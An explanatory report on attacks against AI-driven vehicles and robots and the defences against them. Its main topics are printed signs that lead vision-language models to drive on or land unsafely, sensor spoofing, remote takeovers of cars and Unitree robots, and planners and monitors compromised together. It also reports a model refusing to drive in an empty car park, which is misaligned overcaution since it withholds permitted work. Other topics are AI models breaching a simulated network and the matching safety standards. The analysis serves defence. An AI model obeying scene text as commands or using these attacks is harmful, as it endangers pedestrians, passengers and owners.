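### Reading a sign correctly and obeying it wrongly

Some newer vehicles and robots use vision-language models, which learn from both images and text, to interpret unusual scenes. These models can read a handwritten notice about a closed road, which an ordinary sign classifier cannot. But they may also treat any words in view as instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that a printed sign can change the commands such a model sends to a vehicle.

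Unlike a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a vision-language model can read a stranger's sign correctly and still go wrong by giving its words an authority they should not have. The owner's request and the words in the picture enter the same network, and the model has no reliable way to separate them. Better reading may make the problem worse. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs worked more reliably in new scenes on OpenAI's GPT-4o than on the smaller open model InternVL, and attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

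They tested both models on photographs from the camera of a small robot car with another robot in its way, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o chose to drive on in about 4 per cent of the photographs without a sign, 88 per cent of those with a sign on the other robot and 93 per cent of those with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17, 54 and 42 per cent. In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and a possible collision, then cited the sign's words as a reason to think moving forward was safe.

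In a flight simulator, a drone that had to make an emergency landing always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. With a sign on the dangerous roof, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs. Not every sign worked, and whether a word worked could depend on the sign's colours. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so bystanders might not understand a sign that the machine follows.

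Later studies suggest that the weakness extends beyond two models. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices and found that they still struggled to separate text in the scene from the user's wishes, especially when asked for directions or safety judgments. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers notices on walls and labels on appliances that a robot might read. Its experiments added the text directly to the robot's list of observations, so the attack success rates are upper limits, because a robot using a real camera would misread some of the text.

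These tests mostly used models that are now well behind the best. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but their judgment about physical actions is still erratic. *DrivingBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm in one test, yet refused to drive in an empty car park until researchers reworded the task. This evidence is indirect because the instructions came from users rather than signs.

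A car can't solve the problem by ignoring all text, because some signs are genuine. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a model that was told to drive ahead but followed text on a billboard and turned right. The same model drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. A filter that removed all text would prevent the turn but not the mistake at the closed road. The study's own defence, which checks whether following the text would be appropriate, identified the closed road as unsafe and stopped the car.

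A car on a public street also cannot be limited to instructions from people it can recognize. Burbano and colleagues point out that such a limit might suit a smart speaker in a private home, but passing cars would not recognize a road worker holding up a sign. They conclude that a machine has to check whether an instruction makes sense given its surroundings and its task.

A simple partial rule would be to let text make the car more cautious but never less. A "Stop" sign could then halt the car no matter who held it, but a "Proceed" sign would not make the car ignore an obstacle it had detected. Waymo's separate onboard check of each path could enforce this rule if text cannot influence the check. Anyone with a convincing "Road Closed" sign could still halt the car, just as anyone with a cone can. The rule also fails when a road worker needs to direct traffic into the oncoming lane, because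 the car then has to accept permission to do something it would normally avoid.

### From test sites to public roads

Nearly all this evidence comes from researchers working in simulators, laboratories and car parks, or on private roads. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles that use large AI models, lists simulations, staged physical tests and experiments with real robots. Ismail writes that deceptive signs do not necessarily endanger existing self-driving cars yet.

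The documented attacks on robotaxis in public streets have been much cruder, using cones, eggs, rocks and fire. There is no publicly confirmed case of someone causing a robotaxi crash with a spoofed lidar signal or a sign designed to mislead its software. This is probably partly because a cone is cheap and needs no expertise. Sato and colleagues accept that their equipment is expensive, but see no major technical obstacle to using it on a public road. They suggest that someone might prefer such an attack to throwing rocks because it would damage the reputation of the technology itself.

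The lack of known cases is also fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried. If interference removed a pedestrian from the lidar data, the car's record of detected objects would not include that pedestrian. Investigators would need the raw sensor data to recognise the interference, and someone could take away a deceptive sign before they arrived.

### What each defence stops, and how often it stops the car

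Combining several sensors, known as *sensor fusion*, protects against some deceptions but not others, depending on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100 and each report a false obstacle once in 100 hours, and that these errors are independent. The table uses these invented figures to compare two simple rules for handling disagreement.

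| | Brake if either sensor detects something | Brake only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed in normal driving | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Pedestrians missed when spoofing hides them from the lidar | 1 in 100 | all |
| False stops in normal driving | about one every 50 hours | almost none |
| Response to a false wall in the lidar data | always stops | almost never stops |

Braking when either sensor detects something is much safer for pedestrians. But if all 4,488 of Waymo's cars were driving at once, this rule would cause about 90 false stops an hour, and it would let anyone who could deceive one sensor stop a car. Real systems combine the sensors' evidence in more complicated ways, but they still have to balance missed people against false stops. Sato and colleagues consider fusion helpful but far from sufficient, because researchers have found weaknesses in cameras,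 radar and ultrasonic sensors too. The 1 in 10,000 figure also depends on the sensors' errors being independent, which they no longer are when an adversary deceives both sensors at once.

Maps work well against altered signs, though they don't help a car detect pedestrians. A car with a stop sign on its map can stop there even if stickers hide the sign from its camera, and it can treat a sign as suspect if the map shows none there. But real temporary signs and cones often appear before any map shows them, so a car that obeys them will also stop for fake ones.

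A map is not always independent of the sensors either, because many vehicles work out where they are by comparing lidar data with a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) examined how spoofing can disrupt this method. A vehicle that misjudges its position will look for a mapped stop sign in the wrong place. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the position against inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own movement and don't depend on light from outside. In the paper's tests, this detected the spoofing and reduced the position error. Inertial estimates drift over time, however, so a vehicle that stopped at every small disagreement would often stop unnecessarily.

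Checking sensor readings for consistency over time catches brief deceptions. A car can ignore an obstacle that appears in only one reading, which prevents some false stops but delays its response to real people. Waiting for three more readings at ten a second takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres. If a pedestrian suddenly vanishes from the sensor readings on an open road, the car can also treat everywhere she could have walked since then as occupied. This would have been useful in the Cruise crash too, where nobody was interfering with the sensors. However, this method causes some unnecessary stops for people who have walked away behind a van, and it does not help if the interference begins before the car first detects the person.

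A car can respond cautiously without knowing what is really there. Sato and colleagues note that the interference they used to hide objects leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data, which software should be able to detect. They suggest that the car could then slow down, as human drivers should when they are unsure. The braking distance at 30 km/h is about 5 metres, a quarter of what it is at 60 km/h. In their runs at 30 km/h, the software found the pedestrian in 22 per cent of measurements between 20 and 10 metres away, despite the interference. A car that had already slowed down would therefore have had some chance of detecting the pedestrian and stopping.

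Slowing down also does less harm than stopping when the alarm is false. Dust, heavy rain or another car's lidar might trigger the alarm, and slowing delays the passengers only a little. If a car stops completely whenever its lidar data look suspicious, anyone who can disturb the sensor can halt it, and a sudden stop on a freeway could cause a rear-end crash.

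## Breaking into vehicle and robot software

An intruder who gets into a machine's software can change how the machine responds to a pedestrian it has detected correctly, so the intruder doesn't need to fool the sensors. How much the intruder can change depends on how the machine's computers connect to each other and to the outside world.

### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

From 2010 onwards, security researchers showed that messages sent over a car's internal network could affect its physical systems. Critics replied that an attacker would need to be in or beside the car to send them. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, responded by taking control of some functions of an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee from a distance.

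The hackers got in wirelessly through the Jeep's touchscreen entertainment system and from there reached other computers in the car. During a test drive for the magazine Wired, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*. On the internal networks common in cars at the time, computers acted on messages without checking who had sent them, which was reasonable only while nobody outside the car could send one.

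Fiat Chrysler had released a software update a few days before the researchers went public, as SecurityWeek reported, but at first left owners to install it themselves. On 23 July 2015 the company told NHTSA that it would recall about 1.4 million vehicles from model years 2013 to 2015. It also blocked remote access through the mobile network, which required no action from owners or dealers, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software* (2015). NHTSA warned that the block might not cover every vehicle and did not close other ways in, so the cars still needed the update.

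Fiat Chrysler said it had not determined that the flaw was a safety defect. The regulator replied that the company still had to carry out the recall. The regulator's file listed no crashes, injuries or deaths, only the researchers' demonstration. Crash statistics could not have revealed the flaw, because it would not cause a crash until someone exploited it.

### Six ways in

The table lists the main routes by which an outsider can reach a machine's controls.

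| Route | What an intruder could change | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio, such as Bluetooth | Network settings and, through a flaw, the software itself | A different secret key in each machine, and set-up that requires the owner to press a button on it |
| Mobile connection | Entertainment and navigation, and the brakes if the networks are joined | Blocking of uninvited connections, and a barrier between the networks |
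| Update and account servers | The software of every machine, or functions such as door locks | Signed updates, and a check that the account owns the machine |
| Remote assistance | Answers to the car's questions and suggested paths | Onboard checks that no assistant can override |
| Suppliers | Parts and code, before anyone assembles the machine | Independent inspection, and parts that can reach only what they need |
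| Physical access | Whatever an exposed connector leads to | Disabled test connectors, and a check of the software at every start |

Many weak points are now outside the car. Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) describes a study by Srijita Basu and colleagues in Gothenburg of 413 automotive software flaws reported between 2022 and 2024. The share in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in ten years, partly because researchers now look there more. Intruders still get in with unchanged factory passwords. Thorvaldsen's *Robotaxis are coming to London* (2026) describes a 2024 flaw in Kia's web portal that let outsiders track cars, unlock them and start their engines.

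Companies say remote assistance gives an intruder little power. Waymo's assistants advise the car but don't steer it. Tesla's Lars Moravy told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that nobody outside a Tesla can reach its controls for accelerating, braking and steering, according to Auto.cz's *Jsou robotaxi podvod?*. But Tesla sends new driving software to its cars over the air, so this protection depends on how well the company guards its updates.

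Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) reports Senator Ed Markey's fear that hostile actors who took over an overseas remote-assistance site might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The companies describe systems that wouldn't allow that much control, but an intruder could do harm without steering the cars. In Austin, one wrong answer from an honest assistant sent a Waymo past a school bus's stop arms, and an intruder could give the same answer to many cars. Ride AI's *Why Did 100 Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze?* reports that Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene, and that all seven refused to tell him. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the cars depend on the assistants' answers.

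Rival carmakers buy the same chips, so a supplier's mistake can affect several brands at once. Waymo's newest robotaxi uses a vehicle built by the Chinese company Zeekr. Waymo says these vehicles arrive without connectivity hardware and that it installs its own in Arizona. Blaze Media's opinion column *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026) raises the question of who independently checks the remaining electronics, which include the units that manage braking. Delivering the vehicles without connectivity hardware makes those units harder to contact from outside, but they could still have flaws.

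Physical access matters more for these machines than for a private car in a garage. A robotaxi carries strangers with no driver to watch them, and a delivery robot stands alone on the pavement. *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025) describes exposed test connectors in the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Someone with physical access can normally tamper with only one robot at a time, unless that robot contains a secret that all the others share.

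### Robots that could infect each other

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. It affected the company's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but every machine had the same built-in keys, so anyone with the keys could pose as the owner of any robot nearby. A further flaw then gave the intruder complete control.

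IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes what was, as far as the magazine knew, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. An infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without anyone's help. Makris was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire were testing Unitree's Go2.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. An outside expert advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks until then.

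*Skynet Starter Kit*, which Qu, Xu and Xiao presented at a hacker congress in December 2025, described a fault in Unitree's cloud service that let them remotely take over any G1 connected to the internet. In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published a new way to take over a G1 from within Bluetooth range. The attack worked partly because Unitree's servers would release a robot's key to people who did not own the robot.

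This time the company responded much better. It added an ownership check within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme $5,000, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The check stops strangers from obtaining a key through the cloud, but it doesn't fix the Bluetooth faults, which were in the robot's own software. When the details came out in late August, The Hacker News could not confirm any version that fixed those faults (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme had shown the attack spreading only between two robots in one room, so it isn't known how far it would spread through a warehouse.

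Giving each robot its own key limits the damage if an attacker extracts one. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that Boston Dynamics does this with its four-legged Spot, so a key extracted from one Spot should not work on another.

### When the planner and its monitor fail together

A deceived sensor feeds false information to software that otherwise still works, so a separate check can reject a dangerous path. An intruder who controls the main computer can change both the planner and the check, and perhaps also the records that investigators would rely on. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the G1, a robot that weighs about 90 pounds.

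Suppose a car's planner proposes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor fails to block one such manoeuvre in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that both run on one computer, and that an intruder takes over this computer once in 100,000 hours and always causes a dangerous manoeuvre. With p for the planner's hourly failure rate, m for the share the monitor misses and q for the hourly rate of intrusion, the total is roughly

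q + pm = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷.

The danger is about 100 times what it was. Even a perfect monitor on the same computer would reduce it by only 1 per cent, because nearly all of it now comes from q.

A flaw shared by a whole fleet has a similar effect on a city. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stops dead in traffic on one day in 1,000. The table compares separate faults with a single flaw that stops every car on the same day.

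| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which no car stops | 37 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Chance that ten or more stop on a given day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cars stopped on the worst day | a handful | all 1,000 |

The averages are identical, and for most of the year the fleet with the shared flaw looks better. A city can tow one car a day, but clearing 1,000 cars would take 20 technicians over 12 hours if each car took one technician 15 minutes. An intruder could also time the attack, for example to coincide with an evacuation.

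A malfunction in Wuhan, China, gave some idea of what this would be like. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped, some of them in the middle of the road. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that an outside engineer suspected the cars had lost their connection to the company's servers. Baidu runs over 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly nine in ten may have kept going. China then stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

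People can also disrupt a fleet without breaking into anything. In San Francisco, 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once. The pile-up led the company to disable rides until the next morning, according to Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered*. A limit on how many cars the company sends to one street would have helped, but passwords and encryption would not, because the orders came from real customers.

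### Keeping an intruder away from the brakes

A *signed update* protects new software from tampering during delivery. The maker computes a digital signature from the software and a secret key, and the machine checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the software, the check fails and the machine does not install it. Machines also need to reject old versions, since an out-of-date program with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The signature shows only that someone with the maker's key approved the software. An intruder who steals that key, or inserts code before the company signs the software, can use the update system to send malicious code to the whole fleet.

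Companies can limit that damage by updating a few cars first and watching them for a while. But this delays urgent repairs for the other cars, and malicious code could lie dormant until every car had it.

Carmakers can address the weakness in the Jeep by separating the entertainment system from the controls. A small computer called a gateway sits between them and passes on only a short list of harmless messages, such as the car's speed for display on the screen. Chip.pl notes that poor separation keeps recurring a decade after the Jeep hack. Separation is harder to achieve in robotaxis, because the computer that plans the route needs both outside information and access to the steering.

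Some designers therefore add a small braking controller, with its own processor and sensor, that accepts no commands from the main computer and no updates by radio. It can apply the brakes but never release them. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that robots similarly need safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake.

If this controller misses one dangerous manoeuvre in 100 in the example above, ten times as many as the monitor, it still cuts the total from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, because the intruder can't switch it off. That figure is optimistic, since an intruder who knows how the controller works will choose the manoeuvres it misses. If it detects only what is straight ahead, for example, it won't stop the car from swerving into a cyclist alongside. It will also sometimes brake for obstacles that aren't there.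 And if someone finds a flaw in it, a mechanic has to repair every car by hand, because the controller can't be updated by radio.

### When stopping is the danger

A company that discovers an intruder will want to stop the affected machines remotely, but whether that is safe depends on where they are. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects cases in which robotaxis stopped as a precaution and caused new problems. In 2023, about ten stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In 2026, one reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin.

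Cutting the power may be the worst option for a walking robot. Legged robots correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and Sabouri notes that a 50-millisecond communication delay can make one fall on stairs. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, warn that a humanoid of over 60 kilograms could collapse onto a toddler or an elderly person and trap them. Sitting down first would be safer, but the robot needs working software to do that, and the intruder may have changed the software.

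The stop command is also a target, because anyone who obtains it can deliberately stop cars the way the malfunction in Wuhan did by accident. A company could require two people to approve a stop for more than a few cars and keep the means of approval off its ordinary network, but these measures would slow its response to a real attack.

A gentler first response would be to cap the car's speed, refuse new passengers and direct the car to the next safe place to park. The independent controller could enforce the cap because it needs only the wheel speed to do so. At 10 mph, a car has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. On a freeway, though, a sudden cap of 10 mph would be nearly as dangerous as a stop. An immediate halt makes sense for a car that ignores these commands or is already driving dangerously, since it could do more harm by moving than by blocking the road.

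Cars also need a plan for losing their connection, or anyone who jams the signal can stop them. The mobile network was also down during the San Francisco power cut that swamped Waymo's remote staff with requests, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Remote help that relies on the mobile network is least dependable in the kind of emergency where many cars need it. Waymo later changed its software so that cars handle dead traffic lights more decisively, The Next Web (2026) reports.

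### AI makes flaws cheaper to find

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. That kind of work is becoming much cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately added any vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and in about 15 hours. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

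The test involved no vehicle or robot. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave the models more starting access than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The result is most relevant to the company networks that support a fleet, which include update servers and remote-assistance desks. It has little bearing on a braking controller with no outside connection. In an earlier test somewhat closer to physical machinery, a model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

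Defenders can use the same models. The institute, known as AISI, reports that one model found a five-step weakness in a cloud system for under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Repairing a flaw can take much longer than finding it. A company can correct its own server for every customer at once, as Unitree did with the ownership check. New software for a vehicle or robot needs testing first, because a mistake could affect the vehicle's brakes or the robot's balance. Waymo can then install the update across a fleet it owns, but Unitree has to reach robots in other people's laboratories and workplaces. Some owners may have followed the advice to isolate their robots, which can also cut them off from the repair.

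## Including deliberate attacks in safety analysis and regulation

A safety engineer could treat all these attacks as a special case of an unpredictable environment, with no need for a separate theory. If a car's camera fails to detect a stop sign, the car responds in much the same way whether a branch has grown over the sign or somebody has put a bag over it, and the resulting crash does the same harm. Both kinds of cause are also foreseeable, since branches grow every summer and people have long stolen road signs.

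A sign hidden by a branch and a sign covered by a bag pose the same problem for a car reaching the junction. Anything that keeps the car safe without a visible sign, such as a map or a slow approach, works in both cases. But a person who covers a sign can choose a busy junction, and news of the first crash can lead others to do the same elsewhere.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let e stand for a situation the car might meet, P(e) for how often it occurs and L(e) for the harm that follows. The average risk is

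R = the sum of P(e) × L(e) over all situations,

while the worst case is

W = the largest L(e) among the situations an attacker can create.

P(e) doesn't appear in the formula for W. Suppose a fault makes a car crash and kill one person whenever a certain combination of road markings, shadows and traffic occurs, which happens by chance once in a billion trips. A fleet that makes a million trips a day will have this crash about once every 1,000 days. At the American fatality rate used in RAND's 2016 calculation, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over the same billion trips if trips average five miles. One more death barely changes the comparison, so a company that looked only at averages might reasonably repair something else first.

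Someone who can recreate the combination can cause the crash at will. Ten successful attempts in one day would do as much harm as 27 years of chance crashes. If engineers made the combination ten times rarer in ordinary traffic, the average wait for a chance crash would grow to 27 years, but an attacker could still cause one without waiting.

An attacker can trigger a rare fault in far fewer attempts than it would take to occur by chance. Suppose the fault depends on 30 independent conditions, each of which is met on half of all trips. All 30 are met together about once in a billion trips. If the car brakes slightly later each time one more condition is met, the attacker can adjust the conditions one by one and trigger the fault in about 30 trials. Feedback from real cars is rarely this clear, but researchers design deceptive stickers in a similar way, by following small changes in a classifier's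 score. An attacker could also read about the first accidental crash and recreate its conditions.

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts a computer that goes wrong by bad luck, which it calls Murphy's, with one under an opponent's control, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In one example, a British bank's cash machines had to check PINs while its central computer was busy overnight, so the bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card. It did not tie the encrypted PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money.

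Wear and tear would almost never produce such a card, because the damage would have to turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact. The bank could have tested millions of worn cards without finding the flaw. The thief then taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to check every withdrawal online.

Such flaws can survive years of expert attention. In 1978 Needham co-designed a procedure in which two computers prove their identities to each other in three short messages. Seventeen years later, another researcher found that an impostor could sit between them and pass on their answers. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two chess grandmasters by post and sending each one's moves to the other. Including the computers' names in the messages fixed the flaw. If a flaw in three messages can go unnoticed for that long, a list of ways to mislead driving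 software is unlikely to be complete.

Whether tampering is a special case depends on how the designer describes the environment. The proof of the RSS following distance, for example, already covers hostile braking, as long as it stays within the braking limits the proof assumes. A safety claim based on how often events occur can't be extended to attacks in the same way, because their rate changes with how easy the car is to fool, what an attacker gains and who has heard of the trick.

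Planning for every possible attack would be useless, since someone with a heavy lorry can crush any car. Designers need to decide which attacks to cover by considering how much money, skill and access each one requires. This decision is a judgment, but designers can check parts of it, for instance by asking a test team to build an attack and recording how long it takes.

### Blame and the duty to prevent harm

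David Manheim's 2024 proposal for provably safe cars relied on RSS. In response, Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who advocates machine-checked safety proofs, listed ten malicious uses, including murder for hire, extortion, theft of deliveries, insurance fraud, blocked roads and many simultaneous crashes meant to overwhelm the emergency services. Omohundro argued that a safety analysis has to cover such uses at every level, and that manufacturers should supply certificates that a computer can check. He added that fines and prison deter people but may not deter anyone who can launch harmful AI agents anonymously.

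Manheim agreed that engineers could build guarantees against several of these threats, and thought RSS already ruled out some of them. For example, a car could refuse to start if a check found that someone had changed its software. But he didn't want cars to police crimes unrelated to driving, and would leave explosives to separate systems for detecting terrorism.

Manheim had already written in the proposal that nobody blames a human driver when someone maliciously removes a stop sign, and that existing criminal law can deal with the culprit. A Florida case broadly supports him. In 1996 three teenagers drove through a junction where the stop sign was down, and a lorry hit and killed them. A jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter for removing the sign, although an appeal court overturned the convictions in 2001. In England and Wales, interfering with a traffic sign is a crime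 if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person, even if nobody crashes.

Even if the person who removed the stop sign is to blame, the carmaker may also have had a duty to prepare for missing signs. In 1982, somebody put cyanide into bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in Chicago shops, and seven people died. The poisoner was to blame, but within weeks American regulators required manufacturers to use packaging that would show whether anyone had opened it, because manufacturers could reduce the danger cheaply and customers couldn't. A carmaker is in a similar position, because it knows that stop signs go missing and can change how thousands of cars approach a junction.

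Another participant in the exchange questioned relying on blame at all. Someone who pours oil on a road is at fault for the crash that follows, but the car would also face a slippery road if a lorry had spilled the oil by accident or if the city hadn't salted an icy road. The participant also asked whether a car should recognise a junction as dangerous even if it had never had a stop sign.

Manheim also classed attacks that only force a car to the side of the road as a nuisance, not a safety issue. That seems hasty, since attackers trapped a passenger in San Francisco and a stopped robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance in Austin.

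How much prevention a company owes depends partly on cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Nobody knows the probability of an attack, but a company can use the test to calculate how likely an attack must be to justify a precaution. If a precaution costs $500,000 a year and would prevent an attack causing $50 million in losses, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of such an attack is above 1 per cent. Judging whether the chance is above 1 per cent is easier than estimating it exactly. Some precautions, such as slowing down where walls hide a side street, may pay for themselves through the accidents they prevent.

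The law increasingly separates compensation from blame, which matters because the police may never find someone who covers a road sign. New EU product liability rules will cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product was defective will have to consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If a defect and an attacker together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount it would otherwise owe, but can try to recover money from the attacker. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim when a self-driving car causes an accident, and can then pursue whoever was responsible.

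### Following one stop sign through the analysis

Safety teams traditionally ask what might break, and security teams ask what someone might attack. Analysts using *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead start with the outcomes to avoid and look for ways control over the system could fail. William Young and Leveson later extended STPA to deliberate causes and called the result STPA-Sec.

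In the stop-sign case, the outcome to avoid is death or injury. The hazard is that the car enters the junction when crossing traffic is too close. This description leaves out the sign and the attacker, so safety and security teams can both work from it.

The analysts next draw the chain of control. The city's road department puts up and repairs the sign. The driving software gets information about the sign from the camera and the map, detects crossing traffic through the lidar and cameras, and commands the brakes. For each command, the analysts ask what happens if the software doesn't give it, gives it at the wrong time or ends it too soon. Here the software may fail to brake, brake too late, or release the brakes before the junction is clear. It may also brake for a stop sign that doesn't belong there, which could cause a rear-end crash on a fast road.

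Finally, they look for causes of each dangerous command, including deliberate ones.

| Why the car fails to stop | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Safeguard against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera can't see the sign | A branch or parked lorry | A bag over the sign | A map, and a check for crossing traffic |
| The software misreads the sign | Dirt or glare | Stickers | The same |
| The map doesn't show the sign | The sign is newer than the map | Someone has altered the map | Caution whenever map and camera disagree |
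| The car misjudges where it is | Poor reception among tall buildings | False signals to its sensors | A position check that uses the car's own movement |

The analysts can then write a requirement that doesn't depend on the cause. The car must not enter the junction until it has confirmed that crossing traffic is absent or far enough away, whether or not it has detected a stop sign. If a wall hides the side street until the car is 4 metres from the junction, the earlier braking figures show that the car can approach at up to 14.7 mph and still stop before it enters.

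A car that slowed this much at every junction would hold up traffic on main roads, where only drivers on the side streets have to stop. So the car also needs evidence about who has priority, such as a painted stop line, the map, and the signs facing the other roads. An attacker then has to alter several of these at once, which takes longer and is easier to notice.

Analyzing safety and security together also changes the risk estimate. Suppose something hides a stop sign on one visit in 1,000, and the map lacks one stop sign in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide on one visit in a million. But a city with 5,000 stop signs has about five that the map lacks, and an attacker who identifies one of them, perhaps from a public notice about new signs, can cause both failures at once by covering the sign with a bag. The safety team might have accepted the one-in-a-million figure,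 but the security team would ask how quickly the company can find those five signs and add them to the map.

Cars could report any sign that has disappeared, so that the rest of the fleet slows down there and the city can replace it. However, an intruder could abuse this system by sending false reports to slow traffic across the city. The security team might want cars to reject any map update that fails a signature check, while the safety team might worry that this would leave cars driving on an old map. A car can address both concerns by keeping the old map and driving more cautiously until it receives a valid update.

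STPA-Sec produces no probabilities, and the analysts can overlook causes. A requirement that doesn't mention a cause protects against only some of those oversights. If someone covers the sign and also hides the crossing traffic from the lidar, the car may wrongly confirm that the junction is clear. The analysts would have to analyse the sensors that detect crossing traffic in the same way.

### Four documents and the gap between them

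Safety and security standards have mostly developed separately. In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Simon Burton, then a vehicle safety director at the car supplier Bosch, lists missing and damaged signs among the ordinary uncertainties of driving. He treats resistance to cyberattacks as a separate precondition for safety. Four documents address most of these issues for cars.

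| Document | What it requires of the manufacturer | What it means for a covered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find situations in which working equipment still behaves dangerously, including foreseeable misuse, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Covers branches and dirt, but leaves cyberattacks to other standards |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Analyse threats to the vehicle's electronics, rate how feasible each attack is and manage the risk for the vehicle's whole life | Covers a hacked camera, but a bag touches no electronics |
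| UL 4600 | Argue, with evidence and independent assessment, that the whole autonomous product is safe | Can cover every cause, if the manufacturer's argument includes them |
| UN Regulation 155 | Get approval for a system for managing cyber threats, and show that each vehicle type is protected | Covers threats to electronics, and whether that includes altered signs is a matter of interpretation |

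The ISO and UL documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, while Regulation 155 is binding in countries that apply it. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to those of ISO 21434. The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its list of example threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and a magnet that misleads a sensor in the gearbox, so it covers more than hacking in the narrow sense. A sticker on a sign also misleads a sensor, but it does so from outside the car and without disturbing any component.

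A manufacturer could therefore comply with the first two standards and never properly assess the bag over the sign. The safety team would consider covered signs but estimate their frequency from how often branches grow over them. The security team would know that people act deliberately, but might leave the sign out of its analysis because it isn't part of the vehicle. The company would then record the hazard with a frequency that is much too low.

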